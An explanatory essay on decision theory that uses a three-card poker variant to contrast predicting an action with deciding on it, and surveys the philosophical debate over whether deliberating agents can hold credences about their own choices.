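# Deciding what to do and predicting what others will do: how an agent's knowledge of its own actions differs

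## A card game with four kinds of unknown

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know everything that affects the result. An agent is anything that acts on what it observes, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. The related field of game theory studies choices whose results depend on what other agents choose. Both fields took their modern form in the mid-twentieth century, and economists, statisticians, philosophers and computer scientists now use both. The standard method is to assign probabilities to whatever the agent does not know, then compare the available actions by how good and how probable their possible results are.

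An agent that is still deciding does not yet know what it will do. It can gather evidence about the weather, a diagnosis or a rival's plans and act on its best estimate, but it settles its own action by choosing. Philosophers and game theorists disagree about whether it can also assign a probability to that action before it chooses. An onlooker, however, can predict the action from the agent's habits and circumstances, much as one predicts the weather.

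A three-card game is enough to quantify the difference. The pack holds a jack, a queen and a king, ranked from lowest to highest. You and an opponent each put one chip into the pot (the ante) and take one card, and the third card stays face down. Your opponent moves first and may bet one more chip or pass. If she passes, you both show your cards and the player with the higher card takes the antes. If she bets, you can call, which means matching her chip, or fold, which means giving up your ante. After a call, you both show your cards and toss a fair coin. The winner takes the whole pot on tails, but on heads the loser first takes back the chip they added after the ante.

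You hold the queen, and she bets. Your options are to call or fold, where an option is an action you believe you can perform or not perform, as you choose. You don't know how the coin will land, which card she holds, how she decides when to bet, or whether you will call.

The game is the mathematician Harold Kuhn's, with a coin added and a few rules trimmed. In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950), Kuhn cut the pack to three cards because ordinary poker, with 2,598,960 possible hands, was then far too large to analyse completely. He thought his version kept many of the essential features of the real game, including bluffing.

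### The coin and the card

The coin flip is a random factor, meaning an unknown that a chance process will settle, with odds you know or can estimate. The coin hasn't been flipped yet, so you can't find out how it will land, and the only sensible approach is to average over the two outcomes. If you call with the higher card, you gain two chips on tails and one on heads, or 1.5 on average. If you call with the lower card, you lose 1.5 on average. This kind of average, in which you multiply each possible result by its probability and add the products, is called an expected value.

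Nobody wins 1.5 chips in a single hand, so using the average to guide someone who plays only once needs a justification. One justification relies on repetition. Steven LaValle's textbook chapter *Sequential Decision Theory* explains that in planning problems the result of a single run is unpredictable, but the plan with the best expected cost keeps the average down over many runs. Another justification doesn't need repetition. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out axioms about preference, for instance that someone who prefers apples to bananas and bananas to cookies must prefer apples to cookies. As the engineer Mykel Kochenderfer explains in a Stanford HAI interview, *Designing Decision-Making Algorithms in an Uncertain World* (2022), an agent whose preferences obey the axioms can assign a number, called a utility, to every outcome, and then need only choose the action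 with the highest expected utility. Utility need not be proportional to money. A player down to her last two chips may care more about the second than a rich player cares about ten. The calculations below ignore this and count every chip the same.

Her card is a different kind of unknown, a hidden value. This is a fact that is already settled and that you can't observe but can gather evidence about. You have a credence about it, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, which decision theorists treat as a probability. Before you looked at your own card, your credence that she held the jack was 1/3. Seeing that you held the queen left two cards she could have, so your credence rose to 1/2.

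Then she bet, and the bet is evidence. How much evidence depends on how she plays. Suppose that she always bets with the king, and that with the jack she bets with probability b. (A bet with the jack is a bluff, since it can only win if you fold.) Picture 160 hands in which you hold the queen. In about 80 of them she has the king, and she bets in all 80. In the other 80 she has the jack, and if b is 1/2 she bets in 40. You therefore face a bet in 120 hands, and in 40 of those she is bluffing. Your credence in the jack should drop from 1/2 to 1/3. With p for the chance of a jack given a bet, the general rule is

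p = (½ × b) / (½ × b + ½ × 1) = b / (1 + b)

This is Bayes' theorem applied to one bet, and the usual name for the step is updating.

The two options are now easy to compare. Folding costs you your ante for certain, so its value is −1. Calling wins 1.5 with probability p and loses 1.5 with probability 1 − p:

value of calling = 1.5p − 1.5(1 − p) = 3p − 1.5

value of calling minus value of folding = 3p − 0.5

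With b = 1/2, p is 1/3, so you will lose two out of every three calls. Calling is still worth half a chip more than folding, because it loses half a chip on average and folding loses a whole one. With b = 1/8, she bluffs in only 10 of the 80 jack hands, p falls to 10/90, or 1/9, and calling is worth 1/6 of a chip less than folding. The two options are worth the same when p = 1/6, which happens at b = 1/5.

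The coin and the card both enter these calculations as probabilities. They differ in practice because someone could sell you a look at the card, but nobody can show you the result of a coin toss that hasn't happened. Suppose b is 1/2 and a bystander behind her chair offers to tell you what she holds. You would call against the jack and fold against the king, for an expected value of (1/3 × 1.5) − (2/3 × 1) = −1/6. Calling blind is worth −1/2, so the tip is worth up to a third of a chip.

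### Her bets and your call

So far we have taken b as given. In a real game you would have to estimate it, and up to a point you can do so the way you estimated the card. Suppose you have met two kinds of player, frequent bluffers with b = 1/2 and cautious ones with b = 1/8, and before the hand you think she is equally likely to be either. The average of the two rates is 5/16, so p is 5/21 and calling is worth about 0.21 chips more than folding. You also learn about her from the hand. Frequent bluffers bet more often, so the bet alone should raise your credence that she is one from 1/2 to 4/7. If you call and she turns over a jack, it should rise to 4/5.

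This leaves out the fact that she wants your chips and can think about you. She is an other agent, meaning a chooser whose action depends on her own aims and on what she expects others to do. Suppose she holds the jack. If she passes, she loses her ante, because every other card beats hers. If she bets, the result depends on your card and whether you call. Given what she knows, you are equally likely to have the queen or the king. Suppose also that you always call with a king, and let q be the probability that you call with a queen.

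- Against your king, the bluff loses 1.5 on average.
- Against your queen, it loses 1.5 if you call and wins 1 if you fold, which comes to −1.5q + (1 − q) = 1 − 2.5q.
- Half of each gives −0.25 − 1.25q for the bluff, against −1 for passing.

The bluff is therefore worth 0.75 − 1.25q chips more than passing. That is a gain of three quarters of a chip if you never call with a queen, and a loss of half a chip if you always do. Bluffing and passing are worth the same at q = 0.6, so she should bluff only if she thinks you call less often than that.

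Now go back to your own seat and put the same q into your own sum. If you call with probability q and fold otherwise, you can expect

−1 + q(3p − 0.5)

Here q multiplies the advantage of calling, so it can change the size of that advantage but not its sign. When b is 1/2, the bracket is +0.5, and raising q improves your expected result, from −1 chip if you never call to −0.5 if you always do. When b is 1/8, the bracket is −1/6, and raising q makes your expected result worse. To find out which case you are in, you need p, and to find p you need b, but you don't need q. If the bystander told you how likely you were to call, the information would be worth nothing to you in this game, though it might be quite valuable to your opponent before she bets.

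So q is a forecast for her, which she can get wrong, but a choice for you.

Facts about your own habits can still be relevant to your decision. Suppose you have called with the queen in eight of your last ten chances, and you both remember it. She sets q at 0.8, calculates that a bluff would lose her a quarter of a chip, and doesn't bet with her jacks. Because you know that she knows your record, you should expect fewer bluffs from her. That lowers b and therefore p, and may well make calling a mistake. Your record is relevant here as evidence of what she predicted when she decided to bet. She made that prediction before you began to think about the hand, so folding now will not change it.

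The break-even points of 1/5 and 0.6 depend on the assumptions that she never passes with a king to set a trap and that you never fold a king. They also leave out what she does with a queen. They are not a solution of the game in the game theorist's sense, which is an equilibrium. An equilibrium gives each player a rule for every card at every turn, such that neither player could do better by changing their own rules while the other's stay the same.

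Kuhn found such rules for his own version, which has no coin and also lets the second player bet after a pass. He began with 27 complete plans for the first player and 64 for the second. By discarding plans that are never better than some alternative, such as those that fold a king, he reduced these to eight and four. In the solution, the first player can bet the king as often as he likes, provided that he bluffs with the jack exactly a third as often. When the second player holds a queen, a bet then has a 1/4 chance of coming from a jack, and without the coin, calling and folding do equally well on average at those odds. The second player calls with a queen one time in three, so the first player does equally well on average by bluffing or passing with a jack. Under these rules, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand.

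Kuhn also varied the size of the bet, and the bluffing turned out to be delicate. When he made the bet larger than the ante but smaller than two antes, the first player's optimal rate of bluffing fell to zero. How often a good opponent bluffs is thus partly a fact about the stakes, and someone who carries an estimate of b from one table to another may be carrying the wrong number. (What the probabilities in such a solution stand for, deliberate randomising or one player's uncertainty about another, is a question on which game theorists differ.)

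### The same unknown under different descriptions

An unknown can be modelled as a random factor, a hidden value, another agent or oneself, and the same unknown can be modelled in more than one of these ways. After a shuffle, for example, the order of the pack is already fixed, so it is a hidden value. Most players nevertheless treat the next card as a chance event, and they play no worse for it. But if one player is allowed to peek at the top card or return a card to a known depth, the order matters, and anyone who still treats each draw as random will play badly.

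A decent rule of thumb is that a running credence is useful for an unknown you learn about gradually, such as your opponent's card. Your own queen rules out one possibility, her bet makes the king more likely, and the showdown reveals the card. You learn the result of the coin toss all at once, so a single average is enough. But even the coin could become a hidden value for your opponent. If you played online and a program generated the tosses from a secret starting number, a patient opponent might work out that number from earlier tosses.

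How to treat chance is also a modelling decision. *Sequential Decision Theory* treats "nature" in two ways. The planner either assigns probabilities to nature's moves and looks for the best expected result, or assigns none and looks for a plan that works whatever nature does. This choice can change whether you should call with the queen. With b = 1/2 and a fair coin, calling is better than folding by half a chip. If you keep the 1/3 probability of the jack but distrust the coin completely, you assume it comes up heads whenever you win and tails whenever you lose. A call then gains 1 or loses 2, so its expected value is 1/3 − 4/3 = −1, the same as folding. If you also refuse to assign probabilities to the card and consider only the worst case, you fold, because calling can lose two chips and folding loses only one.

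The choice of description matters most for the opponent. Suppose she is a machine with a fixed program that bets every king and half its jacks. Calling with the queen every time then earns you half a chip more than folding. A player who thinks his reputation has scared the machine out of bluffing will fold and lose that advantage. Now suppose she is a person who has been watching you. If you treat her like the machine and call every time, she notices and stops bluffing, p falls to zero, and each call loses half a chip more than a fold.

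What an opponent is made of doesn't determine which description to use. A strong poker program only follows rules, but if it adjusts to your play, the practical way to predict it may be to treat it as an agent with goals and expectations about you. Many people, on the other hand, play by fixed habit and never think about you. Players can also add randomness to a game. The rules of scissors-paper-stone involve no chance, but any fixed plan loses once the other player knows it, so a sensible player chooses partly at random. Similarly, if your opponent in a card game decides whether to bluff by glancing at the second hand of her watch, she is still another agent, but part of her behaviour is a random factor.

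Your own call can also move from one kind of unknown to another. A week before the game, you might look through your records, notice that you fold queens when you are tired, and estimate how often you will do it next Friday. You are then studying yourself much as your opponent does. Once you face the bet, calling becomes an option for you to choose. Even then, part of the call may still depend on chance, because you could decide to call and accidentally knock the chip to the floor.

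### A textbook list with no entry for the self

Engineers who design automatic decision-makers also sort their unknowns. *Algorithms for Decision Making* (Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray, 2022) organises a textbook around four sources of uncertainty: outcome, model, state and interaction. They apply to the card game as follows.

| Textbook source | What it covers | In the card game | Class used here |
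|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome uncertainty | the effects of an action | how many chips a call will win or lose once the coin lands | random factor |
| State uncertainty | the true state of the environment | her card | hidden value |
| Interaction uncertainty | the behaviour of other agents | when she bets | other agent |
| Model uncertainty | whether the agent's picture of the problem is right | whether the coin is fair; the size of b, if she follows a fixed rule | usually a hidden value |
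| (no entry) | which action the agent will take | whether you call | self |

The lists share three rows. A separate heading for model uncertainty is useful to an engineer, who needs different algorithms when the odds themselves are in doubt. For comparing yourself with the rest of the world, it can be grouped with the hidden values, since the true b is a fact about her that you could learn by watching.

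The last row is the interesting one. When Kochenderfer goes through the list in ordinary words in his interview with Stanford HAI, he includes "uncertainty about the effects of our own actions", but not uncertainty about which action we will take. The omission makes sense for a designer. A decision algorithm takes in information about a problem and produces an action, so it doesn't need an estimate of that action at the start.

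The mathematics has the same shape. The expected utility of an action a, after an observation o, is

EU(a | o) = Σ P(s′ | a, o) × U(s′)

where the sum runs over the states s′ that might follow, P is a probability and U a utility. The action stands to the right of the bar in P(s′ | a, o), the place for things taken as given. The agent supposes that it does a, asks how probable each result would then be, and repeats the exercise for the next action on the menu. At no point does it need a probability for a itself. In the diagrams that Kochenderfer and colleagues use for such problems, chance events are circles and actions are squares, and probabilities belong to the circles.

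Other modellers make much the same distinction. Warren Powell's *Modeling uncertainty* describes a system that changes over time in response to decisions and "exogenous information", which arrives from outside after the decision. This information may depend on the decision (for instance, you see her card at the end of the hand only if you call), but it doesn't include the decision itself.

However, someone does have to predict what the machine will do. Kochenderfer told Stanford HAI that a major part of his group's research is finding ways to check that such systems will behave as expected once people rely on them. The engineer who runs those checks is in the same position as your opponent in the card game. She treats the system's next action as one more uncertain fact, whose probability she can estimate from past behaviour, while the system computes which action is best.

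### Acts and states

The statistician Leonard Savage gave this division its classic form in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), where he built his theory from states, consequences and acts. A state is a way the world might be, described in enough detail to settle everything relevant to the decision except what the agent does. A consequence is anything that might happen to the agent. An act assigns a consequence to each state. In his best-known illustration, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and holds a sixth that may be rotten. The states are "good" and "rotten". The acts are to break the egg into the bowl, to break it into a saucer first, or to throw it away. If the cook breaks it into the bowl, the consequence is a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and no omelette if it is rotten.

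Your decision with the queen fits into a table of the same kind. The figures are chips won or lost.

| | Jack, heads | Jack, tails | King, heads | King, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call | +1 | +2 | −1 | −2 |
| Fold | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The agent assigns credences to the columns, which are states, but not to the rows, which are acts. With b = 1/2, the credences are 1/6, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/3. Multiplying each entry in the top row by its column's credence and adding the results gives −1/2 for calling, as before. In Savage's theory, an agent ranks its acts using its probabilities for states and its utilities for consequences.

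Trying to merge the two shows why he kept them apart. If you treat whether you call as a fact like any other and write it into the states, the four columns become eight, such as "jack, heads, and I call" and "jack, heads, and I fold". Folding has no consequence in a state in which you call, and calling has none in a state in which you fold, so half of the sixteen cells describe something impossible. You can no longer use the table to compare your options, because each column already specifies which one you choose.

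Your opponent does not have this problem. When she holds the jack, her table has three columns: you hold the king, you hold the queen and will call, and you hold the queen and will fold. Your call, which is a row in your own table, is one of these columns. Her credences for the three columns are 1/2, q/2 and (1 − q)/2, and every cell has an entry, whether she bluffs or passes.

This difference between the tables matches the difference between asking whether you will call and asking whether to call. The answer to the first question is a prediction, a view of what someone will do based on evidence about what is likely, such as your record with queens, how late it is, or how much you have lost tonight. Your opponent or a stranger at the next table can ask that question, and it seems you can too. The answer to the second is a decision, which means settling what to do based on reasons for and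 against doing it, such as the size of the pot, the chance of a jack, and what it costs to fold. Deliberation is the weighing of options that leads to a decision. Your opponent may work through the same reasons, perhaps better than you can, but she will end up with advice or a better forecast, and you will still have to put the chip in or keep it.

The two answers can also be opposites without your being confused. Suppose you have folded a queen to her bet on each of the last ten Fridays, and a friend has just told you that she bets half her jacks. Anyone who knows your record but not what your friend said would predict an eleventh fold. You might agree that the evidence supports their prediction. But ten folds are no reason to fold again. The chance that she holds the jack is one in three, so calling is the right choice.

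## A bet on your own choice

Your opponent has also counted those ten folds, and she might put the chance of an eleventh at 0.9. Philosophers disagree about whether you could assign a probability to your own fold while you are still deciding. That probability would be an act credence, which is an agent's credence that it will take a particular one of the options it is choosing among.

Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi are the best-known sceptics. Spohn wrote in 1977 that "probably anyone will find it absurd" to give someone probabilities for things he can do or leave undone as he pleases. Levi's slogan was that deliberation crowds out prediction. This idea resembles Kant's view that we can regard an action either as a natural event with causes or as free. But Kant applied both views to everybody's actions, while the modern thesis, as Wlodek Rabinowicz points out in *Does Practical Deliberation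 Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), distinguishes the person deciding from everyone watching.

### No certainty, no credence or no use

People use the slogan for claims of very different strength. The mildest is that you cannot be certain which option you will take while you are still choosing. If you were already sure that you would fold, there would be nothing left to decide. Plenty of philosophers accept this no-certainty version, including Richard Jeffrey, whose own theory of decision gives probabilities to acts. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, states it more carefully: each option must be compatible with everything you fully believe. You can still be certain that you will either call or fold. You can even give an option probability zero without ruling it out. (Someone who picks a point on a line at random gives each point probability zero, and yet will pick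 one of them.)

On the stronger, no-credence version, while you are choosing between calling and folding you have no probability for either, not even a vague range. The restriction covers only the options you are choosing between now, so Levi does not object to your estimating what you will do next Friday. The view also allows conditional credences, such as how likely you are to fold if you are tired.

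Even so, the gap spreads. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), the fullest attack on the thesis, Alan Hájek imagines choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, when his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. Any credence that she will worry is then also a credence that he will go. A looser connection has the same effect. For an act A and an event E that is more likely if you do A,

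P(A) = [P(E) − P(E | not A)] / [P(E | A) − P(E | not A)]

Suppose he thinks the probability that she will worry is 0.9 if he goes to Iraq and 0.1 if he goes to Italy. If he also thinks the overall probability that she will worry is 0.3, the formula gives (0.3 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1), so he must give going to Iraq a probability of 0.25. Someone with no credence about where he will go therefore can't have one about whether she will worry.

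Levi's 2007 position, the no-use version of the thesis, is milder than all this suggests. He complains that Rabinowicz has him calling act credences incoherent, when he claims that only under further assumptions. He accepts that an agent can have them, but calls them a "useless epiphenomenon", a by-product that does nothing in deliberation, and says the agent should not use them to work out what anything is worth.

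### The price of a ticket

Decision theorists often measure a credence by the bets a person would accept. Suppose a ticket pays 10 if your opponent holds the jack. If you would buy it at any price below 3.33 and sell it at any price above 3.33, your betting rate for the jack is 1/3, and so is your credence. (All the amounts here, including the prices, are utilities.)

We can try to measure an act credence in the same way. You can do A, which is worth 5 to you, or B, which is worth 4. Someone offers you a ticket that pays 10 if you do B. If you buy it at price c and do B, you end up with 14 − c. Without the ticket, the best you can do is 5, by doing A. So the ticket is worth buying if 14 − c is more than 5, or at any price below 9. If the ticket instead pays 10 when you do A, buying it and doing A leaves you with 15 − c, so it is worth buying at any price below 10.

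The implied betting rates are 0.9 for B and 1.0 for A. You will do exactly one of the two, so your credences in them have to add up to 1, but these rates add up to 1.9.

Selling the tickets gives equally strange results. If you sell a ticket on B, you can keep the money and do A, so you gain at any price above zero. If you sell a ticket on A, you will do B to avoid paying out. Doing B leaves you 1 worse off, so you gain at any price above 1.

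| Ticket that pays 10 if you do | Buy at any price below | Sell at any price above |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 |
| B | 9 | 0 |

All four prices follow from the payout of 10 and the difference of 1 between A and B. The calculation doesn't use a credence, so the prices can't measure one. If they did, the two figures in each row would be the same.

The betting rate you should accept also depends on the size of the payout. If the ticket on B pays 2 instead of 10, you should buy it at any price below 1, for a rate of 0.5. If it pays 100, you should buy it at any price below 99, for a rate of 0.99. Your opinion of yourself doesn't change between these offers. Spohn's point was that whether you accept a bet on your own act depends on your net gain if you win, which here must be more than 1, and not on the odds.

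You wouldn't, however, pay 19 for both tickets and collect 10. Once you own the ticket on B, you plan to do B and get 14, before subtracting the ticket's price. If you also had a ticket on A, you could do A and get 15 instead, so you would now pay at most 1 for that ticket rather than 10.

Levi gives a longer argument that uses the ticket on the better option, A. You would buy this ticket at any price up to 10, so your betting rate for A is 1. If betting rates are credences, you are certain that you will do A. By the no-certainty version of the thesis, B is then no longer one of your options. The same would happen in every choice, so there would never be a worse option for a rule such as "maximise expected utility" to exclude. Levi thinks a rule of choice must be able to exclude something, so he gives up act credences.

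### Replies to the betting argument

The prices of 9 and 10 assume that you are sure to follow through. Say you buy the ticket on B for 8. If you then do B, you end up with 6, which is better than 5. But if you do A after all, you end up with 5 − 8 = −3. With a 0.8 chance of following through, the purchase is worth 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 3 = 4.2, which is less than 5, so it is better not to buy the ticket.

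Rabinowicz uses this against Spohn. To be sure of following through, you have to be sure you will act rationally. But if you are sure of that and can work out which option is best, you are also sure which one you will take. Spohn's argument for the no-credence version would then contradict the no-certainty version, which he presumably also accepts.

Rabinowicz makes a similar objection to Levi, using the example of a motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle. She may be happy to swerve out and accelerate, but she won't want to accelerate if she doubts that she will swerve. Likewise, you might be willing to do A and pay 10 for the ticket on A, without thinking that the ticket is worth 10 on its own. Levi answers that he never meant to price the ticket on its own. In his set-up, "buy the ticket and do A" is a single option, and you can be sure of carrying out an option if you choose it. If you price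 the ticket separately, he says, you have stopped deliberating about A. That describes his set-up fairly, but it also means that his betting rate of 1 applies only to buying the ticket and doing A together, which was Rabinowicz's complaint.

Levi's last step also has problems. As Hájek notes, you can be certain that you will make a good choice before you know which choice is good. A strong chess player may be sure that she won't blunder and still need ten minutes to find her move. Until she finds it, she can't rule out playing any of several moves that are in fact bad. Hájek also objects to the idea that an option disappears once you are certain you won't take it. He may be certain that he will order the red wine, but he is still able to order the white, so the white remains an option by the definition used for the card game.

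Rabinowicz also offers Spohn a better argument, which does not assume that you are sure to follow through. Before you are offered a ticket, you think it unlikely that you will do B. Once you are offered the ticket on B for 5, you expect to buy it and do B, so the offer has changed the credence it was meant to measure. But this argument seems to prove too much. A ticket that pays a large sum if you run a marathon next spring also gives you a reason to run it, and hardly anyone concludes that you can have no credence about whether you will. One could remove the ticket's influence by imagining that you forget it as soon as you buy it. That works for the marathon, but not when you are choosing between A and B now, because you have no time to forget.

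Rabinowicz therefore grants that you have no betting rate for an option you are now considering, but he denies that this leaves you without a credence. Hájek illustrates the difference with his own sleep. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, because he does so every night. If he had a bet that paid a million dollars for falling asleep, he would lie awake worrying about it, and his confidence would drop sharply. The bet measures his credence badly because it interferes with his sleep, and it would be silly to infer that he had no credence before anyone offered it.

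This seems to me decisive if a credence is a state of mind that bets usually reveal, but less so if it is only a pattern in the bets someone would take. Frank Ramsey's 1926 theory is close to the second view, since it derives degrees of belief and utilities together from a person's choices among gambles. In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, Liu and Price (2019) compare the theory to a bank of switches that the agent can set as she likes, and an observer works out her credences from the settings. Adding a bet on how she will set a switch only adds a reward for setting it that way. The no-credence version is therefore true in Ramsey's theory for options the agent is now considering. But it is true because of how the theory defines credence, and one can extend the theory to include act credences measured in some other way.

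Rabinowicz suggests one such way. You agree to a price for the ticket on B without knowing whether the other party will make you buy it or sell it. If your act credence for B is 0.3, a ticket that pays 10 is worth 3 to you. At a price of 4 you might have to buy it, and at a price of 2 you might have to sell it, in either case at an expected loss of 1. Only a price of 3 rules out an expected loss. Since you have no idea which side you will be on, the agreement gives you no reason to do B or to avoid it. Rabinowicz admits that people almost always have some idea of what the other party wants. The method also assumes that you judge an agreement by its worst expected value, and the rule that Levi favours for such cases would reject it. So the method shows that an act credence could have some connection with betting, but not that anyone could measure one this way in practice.

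### Whether an act credence has a use

Spohn had a second, simpler argument, and he has told Rabinowicz that it is why the thesis seems so plausible. When you choose, you consider what each act would lead to and how much you would like that. You then take the act you like best, however probable it is. This process doesn't use act credences, so there is no point in ascribing them to you. In the example, A is worth 5 and B is worth 4 whether you think yourself 10% or 90% likely to do A. Likewise, you never needed the probability that you would call in the card game.

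The argument is strong, and even some defenders of act credences accept its premise. The philosopher James Joyce, who thinks act credences are essential for other reasons, agrees that "I am likely to do A, so I should do A" is always bad reasoning. But the argument supports only the no-use version, and the no-credence version requires a further step. Hájek borrows a comparison from Edward Elliott to show why that step is doubtful. In Savage's theory, your preference about whether it rains plays no part in choosing between acts, because your choice makes no difference to the rain, but you can still have that preference.

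Rabinowicz asks why a credence should vanish when you begin to deliberate, even if it is idle. If you had good evidence yesterday that you would fold, you still have it today. He also suggests that the credence can be useful, since someone reading a long menu can skip the dishes she is very unlikely to order and spend her time on the rest. This is sensible, but it also lets habits persist. If you don't consider calling because you nearly always fold, you will miss that your friend's news about her bluffing has made calling the better choice.

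Rabinowicz also suggests a use for act credences in cases such as Death in Damascus, where leaning towards an option is evidence that it will turn out badly, so these credences change during deliberation. Spohn replies that both suggestions treat decision theory as a theory of how deliberation proceeds. He thinks that how deliberation proceeds is a different subject, for which nobody has an adequate theory.

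Hájek looks for work for act credences in existing theories, and he finds a good deal:

- Jeffrey's evidential decision theory, which ranks options by how good the news would be that one had taken them, uses the probability of a state given an act. The usual definition of that probability is P(state and act)/P(act), so it needs a probability for the act.
- A correlated equilibrium in game theory has the players choose in response to signals. As theorists usually present it, everyone knows the probability of every player's actions, including their own.
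- In a trembling-hand equilibrium, each player has a tiny probability of making the wrong move by accident.

None of these examples is conclusive. One can take conditional probabilities as basic, without dividing by P(act), and Hájek himself prefers to do so. Trembling-hand probabilities are for slips in carrying out a decision, like knocking your chip to the floor, and not for the decision itself. The correlated equilibrium is harder to explain away, because Robert Aumann's argument for it assumed that the players begin with the same probabilities for every combination of their actions, and those fix a probability for each player's own acts. Rabinowicz thinks that much of game theory could manage if each player believed only that the others were rational, but he doesn't know whether Aumann's assumption could be relaxed in a similar way. Levi counts it against a theory if it requires act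 credences, so more examples of such theories will not change his mind.

### Beliefs that make themselves true

Joyce keeps act credences because of their role in causing actions, not in justifying them. He argues that to see yourself as free to do A or not, you have to believe that deciding to do A will cause you to do it, and that deciding involves coming to believe that you have decided. Unusually, having these beliefs makes them true under the right conditions.

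The idea has roots in Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). She describes a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If both lists say butter but the basket contains margarine, the detective has written down the wrong thing, while the shopper has bought the wrong thing. Anscombe thought that people know their own intentional actions in the shopper's way, without having to observe them, and she called this practical knowledge.

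Ordinarily you should believe whatever your evidence supports, but David Velleman argued in 1989 that some beliefs about your own actions are an exception. Suppose that believing "I will call" would make it true, and that believing "I will fold" would make that true instead. You will have evidence for either belief as soon as you adopt it, so the evidence you had beforehand doesn't oblige you to adopt one rather than the other. Velleman calls this epistemic freedom.

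Joyce uses the idea to describe how a decision develops, in passages that Liu and Price quote. While A and B seem equally good, you are equally confident of deciding on each. As you work out that A is worth 5 and B only 4, you become more confident that you will decide on A, and when you are certain of it, you have decided. With any other kind of belief, this would be wishful thinking. If you want a picnic tomorrow, becoming surer that it will be sunny won't make it sunny, and in the card game, silently becoming sure that your opponent will pass won't make her pass. But your growing confidence that you will decide on A helps make you decide on A, so it provides its own evidence. Joyce says that someone deliberating therefore need not fit her beliefs about her own acts to the evidence she had beforehand.

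Liu and Price ask when that freedom begins. They imagine a coin with a message on the heads side that the toss came up heads, and a message on the tails side that it came up tails. Whichever message lands face up must be true, but someone could still have evidence beforehand about how the coin will land. Similarly, even if your final belief that you will call is certain to be correct, your ten earlier folds may still be evidence about what you will do.

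I think self-fulfilment does show that predicting and deciding need different reasons. "I will call" and "I will fold" would each come true if you settled on it, so that gives you no reason to prefer either, and you have to choose on other grounds. This also assumes that your decision will bring about the act, which someone who has broken the same resolution many times has good reason to doubt.

### Looking through the question

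Liu and Price think Joyce and Levi are mostly arguing about words. Levi and Ramsey use "belief" for states that should be based on evidence, and they put intentions in a separate category. For Joyce, an intention is partly a belief about what one will do. So when your intention to do A becomes firmer, Joyce says that your act credence rises, and Levi does not. Levi wouldn't deny that people form intentions, and Joyce doesn't think evidence about someone's habits should settle what that person intends. Joyce even calls act credences epiphenomena of decision theory, the same word Levi uses for them.

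The word "agent" is similarly ambiguous. Suppose your phone uses your messages and purchases to estimate the chance that you will call. If you and the phone together count as one agent, that agent has an act credence while it deliberates, but if only you count as the agent, you may not have one.

This diagnosis works well for Joyce and Levi but much less well for Hájek. He says that while you are deliberating, you can hold an ordinary credence about what you will do, based on ordinary evidence such as your past choices. Levi says that such a credence has no place in deliberation, and changing the vocabulary will not reconcile the two views.

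Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, a reply to Hájek, therefore defend a narrower claim, based on what philosophers call transparency. ("DARC" is Hájek's abbreviation for "deliberation annihilates reflexive credences".) If someone asks whether you believed yesterday that it would rain, you search your memory for evidence about your state of mind, but if they ask whether you believe that it is raining now, you look out of the window. You look through the question about your belief to a question about the weather. Roy Edgley gave this feature its name, and Richard Moran explained it in 2001 by distinguishing theoretical inquiry, in which you gather evidence about your attitude, from deliberative inquiry, in which you learn what your attitude is by making up your mind.

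Moran applies the same distinction to action. When you ask yourself what you are going to do now, you ordinarily consider the reasons for each option, and you learn what you will do by deciding. You then know something about a particular person, yourself, and can tell anyone who needs to know.

Liu and Price illustrate this with a guest at a bed and breakfast. Each morning the owner asks him whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order it tomorrow. He answers the first question by deciding and the second by predicting, and his predictions keep turning out wrong. After a week, the annoyed owner asks him whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order it today. The guest can't answer the second question separately from the first. To do so, he would have to observe himself as the owner does, but while he is deciding, he can only answer by deciding.

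He might also struggle for more ordinary reasons. He may be too sleepy to think about two things at once, or his expectation may change too quickly to be worth reporting. Liu and Price accept that such obstacles vary from one kind of mind to another. They imagine a creature that makes random choices by tossing its entire processor in the air, and so can't assess evidence until the processor lands, a difficulty it would avoid if it tossed an internal coin instead. Transparency is supposed to be more fundamental than these obstacles, because it comes from taking responsibility for what one does, and the phone doesn't share responsibility for the toast order even if it predicts it.

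Liu and Price take the core of the thesis to be that deliberating about an act excludes holding a credence about it based on theoretical inquiry. They allow a stored record of what you expected earlier, or a credence that comes from earlier, tentative deliberation. Katia Vavova also emphasizes evidence in her reply to Hájek, *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016). She takes the thesis to be that, while deliberating, you cannot rationally accommodate evidence about what you are likely to do, and she argues that Hájek misses its most plausible version.

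### Testing the core against Hájek's objections

One of Hájek's objections is that on the no-credence version, a credence disappears when deliberation begins and returns when it ends, although the agent has learned nothing that would justify either change. Liu and Price reply that such gaps are common. In their example, Miss Marple is 75% sure that the butler did it. At lunch she learns something relevant, and she spends the afternoon in the garden thinking it over. During that time it would be misleading to say she is 75% sure, and she has no new figure yet. A satnav recalculating a route is in a similar state.

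The comparison helps, but it doesn't show that Miss Marple has no credence at all. If someone in the garden offered her odds of a hundred to one against the butler, she would surely take the bet. She also has new evidence to think about, while someone deciding between red and white wine may have none. Liu and Price acknowledge this difference and use transparency to explain it.

Hájek also finds it odd that onlookers can have credences about your choice when you can't, although you have more evidence than they do. You know your own past, and you can notice a slight inclination towards the red wine that nobody else could detect. Liu and Price answer that your advantage is that you can find out by deciding. That explains why you don't need a forecast, but if you notice that you are leaning towards the red, it still seems natural to say that you are more likely to order it. Liu and Price can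 allow this by treating the inclination as the result of earlier deliberation. But then you have an act credence while you are choosing, and they have given up the unqualified no-credence version.

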